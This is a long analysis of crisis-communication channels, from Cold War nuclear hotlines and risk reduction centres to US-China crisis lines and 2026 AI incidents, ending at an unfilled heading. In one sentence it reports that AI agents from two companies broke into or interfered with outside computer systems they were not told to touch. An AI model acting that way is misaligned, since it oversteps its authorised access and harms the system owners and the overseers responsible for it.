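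In September 1986 the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later. It applies when an accident at a reactor or other nuclear facility releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people in another country. The state responsible must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and exactly where. It must then supply details such as the probable cause and the amount released. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

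This threshold is easier to apply than the one in the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, under which officials can only guess whether an event might create a risk of war, because scientists can estimate how far a radioactive cloud will travel. Other countries with radiation monitors will also probably detect a large release within days, so hiding one gains very little time. They usually cannot detect a software fault until it harms them.

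### The loss of K-219

On 3 October 1986, missile fuel leaked into a launch tube on the Soviet submarine K-219 and exploded. The submarine was several hundred miles from Bermuda, carrying about 30 nuclear warheads. Three crew members died in the explosion and fire, and a fourth died after shutting down the reactors by hand. K-219 sank three days later, after its towing cable broke.

According to the National Security Archive (2016), Moscow informed the United States on the day of the explosion. Bernews' *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019) reports that the message reached President Reagan a day later. Reagan wrote in his diary that there was "no danger of nuclear accident" and that the message came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. "Seems Chernobyl had an effect," he added.

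The minutes of the Politburo (1986) for 6 October show how little the Soviet leaders knew when they decided to tell the Americans that the submarine had sunk. Gorbachev asked whether the crew had been incompetent and whether the sinking could have been sabotage, but Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, the navy's commander, had no firm answer. Gorbachev was nevertheless pleased with the first message to the Americans. Reagan had thanked him for it, and the Americans had offered help and told Moscow that their aircraft would be in the area. The Soviet disclosure had prompted an American one, which made Soviet crews less likely to misread why the aircraft were there.

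The second message was less candid than the discussion that produced it. Chernavin told the meeting that the warheads could not cause a nuclear explosion, but that corrosion would slowly release some radioactivity near the seabed. Gorbachev at first wanted to mention this possibility, but by the end he wanted to say there was no threat of contamination. He also wanted to announce vague "organizational and technical measures" to discourage the Americans, who had raised part of another Soviet submarine years earlier, from raising this one.

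The National Security Archive attributes the change since April to the damage that secrecy over Chernobyl had done to the Soviet Union's reputation, and to the Reykjavik summit, where Gorbachev and Reagan were due to meet within days. Openness was also much easier this time. American forces were watching the evacuation, so Moscow could not have kept the accident secret for long. The navy was in radio contact with the captain, whereas the first reports from Chernobyl had understated the damage. Chernavin assured his colleagues that the submarine was an old design with no new secrets. Because Moscow had so many reasons to be open, K-219 provides little evidence of what it would have done if its newest submarine had caught fire with no American forces watching.

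### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, the former navy secretary, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023), the senators wanted centres where the two countries could also discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in contact during an act of nuclear terrorism. The governments agreed to a narrower role for the centres. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for this, but CIA reports from the talks indicate that the Soviet delegation had insisted on it.

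The two sides signed the agreement in September 1987, and the centres opened on 1 April 1988, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet Ministry of Defence. The State Department has published the full terms. The centres exchanged faxes by satellite, each side writing in its own language, as on the hotline. They began with the notices of missile launches required by the agreements of 1971 and 1972, and the governments could add others. Both sides agreed in advance on the content and format of each type of notice. Either side could also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. Messages were confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise.

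The hotline continued alongside the centres, reserved for heads of government. The directive that set up the American centre ruled out a crisis role for it but ordered a 24-hour watch (White House, 1988). The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes three eight-hour shifts, with a Russian speaker always on duty and a manual of procedures for each message.

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. Later treaties added more messages, especially New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Between messages, operators tested the line every two hours.

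### Routine messages and emergencies

In 1967 officials had to learn how the hotline worked in the middle of a crisis. A centre that handles several messages a day has settled the practical details long before an emergency. Its messages follow a fixed layout, so there is less wording to mistranslate or take offence at. Routine notices need no new approval, because senior officials agreed to them when they signed the treaty. A message from the centre does not itself suggest that something is wrong, whereas a substantive message on the hotline is unusual.

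The best-known emergency message went out on 11 September 2001. The United States was raising its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step readiness scale, and feared that Russia would misread this. The usual military link had failed after a hijacked aircraft hit the Pentagon, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow about the alert and say it was "not directed at Russia".

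The message was an easy test of the channel, because people in Moscow could see on television why American forces were on alert, and President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone and offer help. Gottemoeller, who once oversaw arms control at the State Department, and Zhukov believe the centres have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. The message does show that a channel built for treaty paperwork could carry an urgent warning when another link had failed.

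The routine exchanges have also continued despite a collapse in relations, though most of the information is no longer shared. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American officials told TIME that Russian notifications would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. Operators still exchanged messages every two hours, and Russia still gave notice of some missile launches. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) describes the American centre as still working round the clock.

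### The agreements of 1988 and 1989

The Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement of May 1988 gave the new centres much of their early work. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. It remains valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. Unlike the 1971 rule, the agreement covers tests in any direction, so neither side has to decide whether a particular test might look threatening.

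The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, in force from January 1990, requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that includes heavy bombers. It would probably not have covered Able Archer, which was a headquarters exercise.

In June 1989 the two countries' top military officers signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. It covers four situations:

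- Troops, ships or aircraft enter the other country's territory by accident or in distress.
- A laser could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment.
- Forces obstruct each other in a "special caution area" that both governments have designated.
- One side interferes with the other's command networks in a way that could cause harm.

The agreement gives commanders radio frequencies and standard phrases for contacting each other on the spot. They must end the incident quickly and peacefully, and a joint military commission reviews such cases every year.

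The procedure for interference allows for an innocent mistake. Soldiers who think nearby forces of the other side are disrupting their communications may tell them. Those forces then check and must stop the interference if their equipment is the cause. They do not have to explain themselves or admit that they meant harm. But the procedure depends on the suspected unit being close by and able to find the transmitter responsible.

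### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian Foreign Ministry notified the foreign embassies in Oslo that scientists would launch three research rockets from Andøya, in northern Norway, on unspecified mornings between 15 January and 10 February. The ministry identified the largest as a four-stage Black Brant XII, gave the areas where its stages would fall so that ships could keep clear, and said that no reply was necessary.

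The Black Brant took off on 25 January to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews, who had not expected it, raised an alarm. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, according to the Nuclear Museum, but this one was far bigger, about the size of an American Trident II submarine missile. Some Russian officers also worried that a real attack might begin with a single missile exploding high above the country to blind its radars.

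Accounts differ on where the notice got lost. The Nuclear Museum says it never reached Russian officials. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say it reached the Foreign Ministry but not the Ministry of Defence. EUCOM, the American military command in Europe, says only that nobody passed it on to the radar technicians. The military may instead have received the notice and expected another small rocket. Norway had followed its usual procedure, but because it had not asked for a reply, it could not know that the procedure had failed.

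Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have arrived if Norway had been able to send it to the Russian risk reduction centre, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. That seems likely, but someone would still have had to forward it to the radar stations, and crews there would have had to remember it throughout a launch period of almost four weeks. It would have helped more if Norway had asked for confirmation and sent a second message on the morning of the launch, or had said plainly that this rocket was much larger than the earlier ones.

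### How close the 1995 alarm came to a launch

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects competing accounts of the alarm. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". In such accounts, President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase that connects Russia's leader to the nuclear forces and had minutes to decide. According to one newspaper, he came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals.

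Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gives a milder account. The computers automatically sent the warning as far as the briefcase, but officers assessed it within minutes, and it reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. Podvig doubts it even reached Yeltsin. He thinks the early-warning army's command centre dealt with it, and officials may have staged the scene with the briefcase the next day. He rates the incident 3 out of 10 for danger.

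Several people had reasons to exaggerate the incident. Russia's army was doing badly in Chechnya, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The forces that ran the early-warning system were trying to keep the missile forces from taking it over, so an alarm they had handled well was useful to them. Podvig's view relies partly on private conversations, and he disagrees with Sokov about how far the warning travelled. But they agree that officers resolved the alarm quickly, and nothing suggests that Russia prepared to fire. The "eight minutes" seem to refer to the time available for a decision, not how close Yeltsin came to making one.

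### The joint warning centre for the year 2000

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of a year and might have read 2000 as 1900. American officials worried that this might make a Russian warning satellite produce false data or stop working, though they did not expect it to launch a missile. In September 1999 the two countries' defence ministers agreed to have their officers watch for launches together, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* reports. Russia had broken off the preparatory talks that spring to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

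The centre opened at an air force base in Colorado at the end of December. Each shift had three American officers, three Russian officers and two interpreters. The *Los Angeles Times* article "U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side" (2000) lists the seven facts they could share about a launch: its time, starting point and direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster and the number of missiles. If Russia's system showed an attack, officers in Moscow could phone their colleagues in Colorado and ask what the American sensors had detected.

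All the data came from NORAD, which supplied processed results and withheld the raw measurements. Russia refused to contribute any sensor data, apparently because this would have exposed the weaknesses of its system. Moscow therefore had to trust the country it would suspect of attacking. Having its own officers in the room helped only a little, since they saw only what NORAD chose to show them. They had some chance to check the data before the new year, when the centre detected three Scud missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya. A few more launches that Moscow already knew about would have helped it judge better whether the American reports were reliable.

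Neither country reported a false attack warning over the new year, so the centre never had to deal with one. Officials hoped it would lead to a permanent centre, and in June 2000 the two presidents agreed to build one in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gives the Moscow centre's purpose as limiting the consequences of a false warning of missile attack. According to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents' *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), the agreement would last ten years and could be extended.

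The centre never opened. About a year after the signing, a Pentagon official explained that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction work (Fox News, 2015). Eight years after the signing, lawyers were still discussing liability (State Department, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting*, 2008). These were ordinary disputes that determined leaders could have settled. The temporary centre had a fixed deadline and stood on an American base, which probably explains much of the difference.

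### The cyber channel and the 2016 election

In June 2013 the United States and Russia expanded these arrangements to cover computer networks. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* presented this as an extension of traditional confidence-building measures. The two countries' computer emergency teams would share technical information, the risk reduction centres could carry questions and warnings about cyber incidents, and senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin got a separate direct line. This is the closest precedent for messages between rivals about an AI incident, because it dealt with software whose behaviour is hard for outsiders to trace to anyone's orders.

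The first serious use of the cyber channel came in the autumn of 2016. Hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic Party and scanned state election systems, and American agencies held the Russian government responsible. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted at least five direct warnings to Moscow. President Barack Obama confronted Putin in person on 5 September. On 7 October Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin, and the administration publicly accused Russia the same day. The message on the cyber channel referred to that accusation, so it contained little that was new to Moscow.

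The two sides exchanged eight messages, four each, but only three had substance. The Americans sent the initial warning and then technical details of the hacking. The Russians denied any connection and said they had also been victims of some of the same activity. Rice did not regard using the channel as an escalation. Russian officials had often complained that the Americans were not using the official channels, and using this one removed that excuse.

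Officials later disagreed about the quality of the American message. The emptywheel post *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) quotes an NBC News report that Obama used the phrase "armed conflict". An intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" and gave no clear warning of the consequences. emptywheel was more alarmed that someone had leaked criticism of a confidential exchange. If governments expect their messages to appear in the press, they will write them for the public.

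The speed of the connection made almost no difference, because attribution took months. Rice told the committee that the intelligence agencies needed longer than the White House had hoped to reach a firm conclusion. Avril Haines did not want to publish a finding and then have to withdraw part of it. The secretary of homeland security said that, as of 1 October, the administration still had not decided to name Russia.

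Moscow's denial was also weak evidence. If criminals in Russia had acted without the government's knowledge, Moscow could have used the technical details to find them. But the government had ordered the operation, so the details mainly showed it how much the Americans had discovered. Gorbachev had reported his own country's accident in 1986, and Reagan could thank him without conceding anything, whereas any helpful answer from Putin in 2016 would have been close to a confession.

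Rice thought the warnings might have had some effect, because Russia seemed able to do more before the vote and did not, but she admitted that nobody could be sure. Because there were five warnings, it is also impossible to tell what the channel itself contributed. The channel has been used little since. From 2017 to 2022 the American centre handled 26 cyber notifications of all kinds, including those exchanged with European countries, compared with almost 12,900 notifications under New START.

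## US–China crisis lines, 1998 to 2025, and why calls went unanswered

The United States and China agreed on their first crisis line in 1998, 35 years after the US–Soviet hotline opened. They began talks on it after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, when China held military exercises near the island and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. In most crises since then, American officials who called Beijing have waited hours or days for an answer or never received one.

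### The leaders' line, the maritime agreement and the defence link

The leaders' line is a secure telephone link between the US and Chinese presidents. According to International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), President Bill Clinton used it in 1998 to ask the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons after India had done so. In Mishra's interview *China* (2024), Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese security policy, says that on the Chinese end a telecommunications office in the central leadership's bureaucracy receives and forwards messages, including those on some military lines.

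The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in January 1998, sets up regular meetings. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* provides for two or three days of talks a year, led by an admiral or general on each side. Both sides must agree to every item on the agenda. Suggested topics include search and rescue, communication between ships that meet, and how to avoid accidents at sea. The two sides can also agree to hold a special meeting about a specific concern. Unlike the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, this one contains no rules for captains or pilots. The two militaries added some in 2014, but they are voluntary and do not cover encounters in territorial seas, whose limits the two governments dispute in the South China Sea.

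The Defense Telephone Link connects the two defence ministries, which signed the agreement in February 2008 after years of talks. DVIDS's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008) records the first call that April. Xinhua's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008) reported that the link would provide "instant contact", especially in emergencies. In practice, calls are made by appointment, which the caller requests in writing, giving the reason, a proposed time and the names of both speakers.

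Crisis Group and others report that a caller must give 48 hours' notice. That is the normal rule, but a 2015 annex, published by the USC US-China Institute, makes an exception: "During a crisis, a call may be requested without advance notice." The other side should still reply in writing within 24 hours but may refuse, so a government can take a day to turn down a crisis call and still follow the rules. If the person requested is unavailable, either side can suggest somebody else, and the two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal. The procedure is voluntary.

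### The Belgrade embassy bombing, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 others. Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake and tried to telephone Jiang, who did not take the call. Clinton sent a letter on 9 May, and the next day a White House spokesman said that Clinton would talk when Jiang was ready.

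Chinese officials were talking to the Americans during this time, but only to protest. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* says a deputy foreign minister saw the American ambassador on the afternoon of 8 May. On 10 May the foreign minister gave him four demands: an official public apology, a thorough investigation, publication of the results and severe punishment of those responsible. China suspended high-level military exchanges the same day. Jiang finally spoke to Clinton on 14 May. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), he said he had received Clinton's letter and noticed that Clinton was apologising again.

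An American envoy, Thomas Pickering, went to Beijing in June with the official explanation that errors in several parts of the US government had caused the bombing. China rejected it as unconvincing. The two governments still agreed in July on a payment of $4.5 million for the casualties, and in December on $28 million for the damaged embassy. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* notes that many Chinese still believe the bombing was deliberate.

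An earlier call might have calmed feelings, but it could not have settled the question of intent. Clinton could offer only his word in the first week, and the investigators needed more than five weeks. Jiang's refusal was also temporary. The Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan Gambit a Seeming Boon to U.S.-China Ties* reports that he took a call from Clinton about Taiwan in July, when Washington was siding with Beijing against a statement by Taiwan's president.

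### The collision near Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan Island, and China held its crew of 24.

The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, needed almost half a day to find someone at the Foreign Ministry who would talk to him. It was a Sunday, and most of the Chinese bureaucracy was closed (Los Angeles Times, 2001). By noon in Beijing, the collision was already the lead story on CNN, according to *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (ADST, 2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections.

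Neither side used the leaders' line, so this was not strictly a failure of the line itself. President George W. Bush and his aides discussed a hotline call on the first evening but thought it premature, according to a Newsweek report carried by Digital Journal. US officials tried other routes, but Dennis Wilder, who then led the CIA's analysis of China, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* that Jiang, the foreign minister and the defence minister would not come to the phone. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, eventually found her counterpart in Argentina and had local officials take him a phone. She said in The Wire China's *The Hainan Spy Plane Crisis* (2026) that the two countries had no permanently active hotline like the one with Russia, so the leaders' line had evidently made little impression on her.

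Each government took a public position before it had heard the other. Prueher called the Chinese account unlikely although his embassy did not yet know the cause, and China demanded an apology at about the time of the first official meeting. China said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into a fighter that was flying parallel to it, 300 metres away. At a later meeting Prueher, a former navy pilot, used his hands to show why this could not have happened. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, thought the Chinese diplomats looked shocked, and on that basis assumed that their own military had deceived them. If he was right, those diplomats could not have given a true account even if they had answered the phone immediately.

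The two sides settled the matter with a letter, which Prueher signed instead of the president. It expressed sorrow over the pilot's death and regret about the unauthorised landing, but did not accept blame for the collision. China told its public that the United States had apologised, and released the crew after holding them for 11 days.

### The reassurance of 2020

The defence link had its clearest success in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that the United States would attack Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, before the American presidential election. The Pentagon learned of this partly through unofficial meetings of scholars and retired officers. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Chad Sbragia, a Pentagon official responsible for China, then used the link to say that no attack was coming. Sbragia told Crisis Group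 that his Chinese counterparts called the information extremely important.

The link was in fairly regular use by then. The Pentagon counted two high-level calls in 2017, three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020.

### The Pelosi visit of 2022 and the balloon of 2023

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin both tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). China held large exercises around Taiwan and cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime meetings. Pelosi left and the exercises ended without a negotiated settlement, but the dialogues stayed suspended until President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to reopen military contacts. A call could have clarified what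 each side's forces were about to do, but the dispute was not a misunderstanding. American officials told Freeman and McFarland that it was like "watching two trains on a collision path", with each side sure of its right to proceed.

In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed its territory. Austin asked to speak to Defence Minister Wei Fenghe over the defence link. Wei refused, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Biden and Xi did not speak during the incident either, although Wilder says Biden repeatedly asked to. Beijing maintained that the balloon was a civilian craft that had blown off course, while Washington maintained that it was there to spy. They never resolved the dispute, but it faded as senior officials resumed visits that summer.

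### The Chinese explanation

Chinese experts argue that crisis lines and safety rules encourage risky American conduct by making it safer. Freeman and McFarland describe this as an objection to "seatbelts for speeders". "Don't come, and then it will be safe," one Chinese expert told Crisis Group about American patrols near China. In *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management* (2025), Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at a Chinese state think tank, writes that Washington wants to manage crises after provoking them, while China wants to prevent them.

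American ships and aircraft operate near China far more often than Chinese ones do near the United States, so an agreement that makes encounters safer benefits the American military more. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the weaker power cannot safely be as open as the stronger one. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, had roughly equal forces and each feared a surprise attack by the other, so both had a reason to talk.

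The collision near Hainan fits this explanation best, because it arose from the kind of surveillance flight China wanted to stop. The Pelosi visit fits too, since China had objected in advance and regarded the visit as the danger. The explanation fits the Belgrade embassy bombing less well, because a quick call after an accidental bombing was unlikely to encourage the United States to bomb another embassy. It fits the balloon incident worst, because the balloon was Chinese and had entered American airspace, so by China's own argument the time to prevent a crisis was before it arrived.

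Chinese experts do see some value in crisis lines. Zhang wants more of them, at several levels and open around the clock. Others told Crisis Group that Beijing would certainly answer in a "real crisis", and the calls in 2020 are some evidence for that.

### Slow decisions, bargaining and penalties

American analysts stress how the Chinese system makes decisions. Officials below the top leadership cannot decide for themselves to talk to an American counterpart, and could be accused of foreign influence if they did. A request on the defence link goes first to an office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, instead of to the person the caller wants. Until the leadership has chosen a position, whoever answers has nothing to say. Moriarty says that in 2001, as after the Belgrade bombing, Chinese officials waited for their leaders to decide. On Hainan, local officials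 told Ted Gong, an American consul, that they had no telephone line to Beijing.

Slow decisions therefore explain the first hours and days of the 1999 and 2001 crises quite well. They explain 2022 much less well, because the American press had discussed Pelosi's plans for weeks and Chinese leaders had ample time to prepare an answer. In 2023 Wei's ministry gave a reason for refusing Austin's call, so the refusal was deliberate.

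Refusing a call can also be a bargaining tactic. Freeman and McFarland find that Chinese strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. In 1999 Jiang did not speak to Clinton until after his foreign minister had presented the four demands, and by then Clinton had apologised publicly. In 2001 the Chinese government held the crew while it demanded an apology. But Wilder, who had to explain the delay to an impatient White House, thought that Jiang mainly needed time to mourn the pilot in public and calm an angry population. Chinese censors were removing appeals to attack American diplomatic buildings, and Jiang left on a tour of Latin America. Neither suggests that he wanted to raise the pressure. Another government cannot easily tell whether a leader is bargaining or waiting for tempers to cool.

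Another explanation is that China cuts off talks as a penalty. Crisis Group quotes a Chinese description of cancelled meetings as a "low-cost but highly indicative policy tool". The suspensions of 1999 and 2022 clearly served this purpose, and the remark about the "proper atmosphere" in 2023 suggests that refusing Austin's call did too. In 2018 China called off talks between the two countries' joint staffs because the United States had imposed sanctions over Chinese purchases of Russian arms. This kind of penalty removes the channel when the risk of misunderstanding is highest.

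The United States also contributed to the silence. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin had no contact with any Chinese counterpart for more than a year, partly because Washington insisted that he speak to General Xu Qiliang, who outranked Defence Minister Wei Fenghe. Beijing had already proposed a call with Wei and took offence.

There are too few cases to settle on one cause with confidence, but when calls got through, the Chinese side wanted something from them. In July 1999 Jiang wanted support on Taiwan, and in 2020 Chinese commanders wanted to know whether an attack was coming. Beijing usually did not answer when the American caller mainly wanted to explain, reassure or complain.

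### What lasted

The maritime meetings have lasted longest, with officers meeting almost every year since 1998. They have often argued about the agenda, because China wants to discuss why American forces are in the area at all, while the United States wants to discuss only how to avoid collisions. In 2005 the two sides created a separate forum for policy disputes, but the argument continued, and the Chinese delegation stayed away from a meeting in December 2020 because of it. The delegation attended a meeting a year later. The meetings resumed in 2024 after the 2022 suspension.

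Some experts credit the meetings and the 2014 rules with making Chinese crews more professional. Crisis Group noted in 2022 that there had been no major incident since 2001, but considered the agreements' effect hard to measure. The US–Soviet naval meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, whereas the US–China meetings stopped for more than a year over a visit by one American politician. A narrow agenda has helped the two navies resume their meetings, but it has not prevented political disputes from interrupting them.

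A little-known line for satellites, set up in 2015, has an even narrower purpose. Zhao says the US military can use it to warn its Chinese counterparts directly of imminent collisions, without going through the foreign ministry or the embassies. A satellite's path can be calculated from physics, and a warning doesn't require either side to apologise.

### A line that must work within hours

None of these channels is known to have produced an answer from a senior Chinese official within hours of an unexpected accident. That is a poor precedent for the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026, since harmful software can spread while leaders are deciding whether to take a call. Pacific Forum (2022) published a warning that another hotline would only give false hope. Crisis Group suggested shortening the defence link's deadlines, but that helps only if the person who receives the request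 has permission to answer.

A written message depends less on such permission than a call does. Clinton's letter reached Jiang days before he would take a call, and Jiang could read it without appearing to give in. Freeman and McFarland support a proposal for a text line on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. Leaders could authorise these acknowledgements in advance because they would commit nobody to anything. The sender would also know that the message had arrived, which they can't learn from an unanswered call.

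The sender should also include facts that seem too obvious to mention. Crisis Group describes an exercise in which American and Chinese experts had to respond after a Chinese live-fire drill brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The organisers told only the Chinese team that it was an accident. In the first call the Chinese players left this out because they assumed the Americans already knew. The Americans noticed how little they were hearing and began to wonder whether the shooting had been deliberate. They learned that it was an accident only when they asked directly.

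Silence from Beijing after an accident, even for the first 12 hours, is also weak evidence of hostile intent. China answered slowly or not at all in 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, and it was not preparing to attack the United States in any of those cases.

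## AI incidents in 2026: who was told, when, and how they were read

In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on board. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. That summer, AI agents belonging to the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or interfered with outside computer systems that nobody had told them to touch. The ship case was an AI incident but not a rogue-system incident, because the chatbot only gave a wrong answer, which people then acted on.

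### The false report about a Chinese ship

The public learned of the ship on 18 September from CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cited four anonymous sources. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. A chatbot combined this with public information and classified intercepts, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

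According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already flying when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

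This account depends on very few people. *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (Slashdot, 2026) reproduces a CNN passage in which two sources describe the boarding preparations, and one of them and a third person mention the aircraft. One source called the report "entirely false", although CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Nor could CNN establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer AFP, the news agency whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

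Three senior Democratic senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated map data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators released nothing that independently confirmed either case. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for catching them. Nobody outside the government can tell how many such reports went unchecked, because nobody records an uncaught error as a near miss.

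### Whether China was told

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Washington told Beijing about the mistake, at the time or later. Chinese state media took their facts from CNN. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), published in the state-run 环球时报 (the Chinese-language *Global Times*), reported on 19 September that American officials had not responded and that nobody had named the ship. Chinese leaders may have known more than their newspapers printed, but there is no public evidence of it.

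The United States had little reason to volunteer the information. The ship had sailed on unharmed, and explaining would have revealed that American agencies had intelligence about its manifest. Even an agreement like the one Washington and Moscow signed in 1971 would not have required a message about a ship's cargo. An agreement on AI incidents would cover a case like this only if it included near misses.

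Saying nothing was still risky. If the ship's crew or a Chinese warship had noticed the aircraft and reported them, Beijing would have had to work out why American forces were closing in on a Chinese vessel. When President Johnson faced a similar problem in 1967, his officials explained the flights towards the USS *Liberty* before Moscow asked about them.

### Comparison with the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

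The false report resembles the alarm that Stanislav Petrov correctly judged to be false in September 1983. In both cases a machine misinterpreted genuine data, and people caught the error before anyone used force. Most of the steps between the error and its discovery were different.

| Step | Soviet alarm, September 1983 | American report, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The system takes sunlit clouds for five missiles | A chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo |
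| Form of the warning | An alert from a system that officers know to be unreliable | An ordinary-looking intelligence report |
| Check | Petrov's crew looks at the equipment and the satellite's picture | Officials re-examine the report and how the analyst made it |
| Time limit | Minutes, set by the missiles' flight | The planned hour of boarding, which American commanders chose |
| Forces | Nobody prepares to launch | Aircraft fly and a boarding party gets ready |
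| What the rival knows | The United States does not know it is a suspect | China apparently does not know either |
| Publication | Early 1990s, by a retired general | Within about six months, through anonymous sources |

Petrov knew that a new and unreliable computer had produced his warning, and he discounted it accordingly. The American officers apparently thought they were reading an analyst's work. The difference can be very large, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 1 ship in 1,000 carries weapons components, and that a careful analyst and a chatbot would each identify 90% of those ships. The analyst wrongly accuses 1 harmless ship in 2,000 and the chatbot 1 in 50. For every 100,000 ships, the results would be:

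| | Careful analyst | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ships correctly accused | 90 | 90 |
| Ships wrongly accused | about 50 | about 2,000 |
| Chance that an accusation is right | about 64% | about 4% |

With these numbers, a commander who mistakes the chatbot's finding for the analyst's will believe it about 15 times more strongly than is warranted. The chatbot had interpreted both the public information and the secret intercepts behind the report, so the two kinds of source did not support it independently, though they may have appeared to.

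The shared format recalls the American false alarm of June 1980, when NORAD's routine line checks looked like attack warnings. Under rules like those the Pentagon adopted afterwards, the analyst would have had to label AI-generated conclusions, and somebody would have had to read the original manifest before aircraft took off. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made much the same recommendation about checking several sources.

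The Americans had far more time than Petrov because a cargo ship cannot disappear in half an hour. Commanders could have followed it while somebody checked the manifest, but the check came only just before the boarding.

### Whether it "almost started a war"

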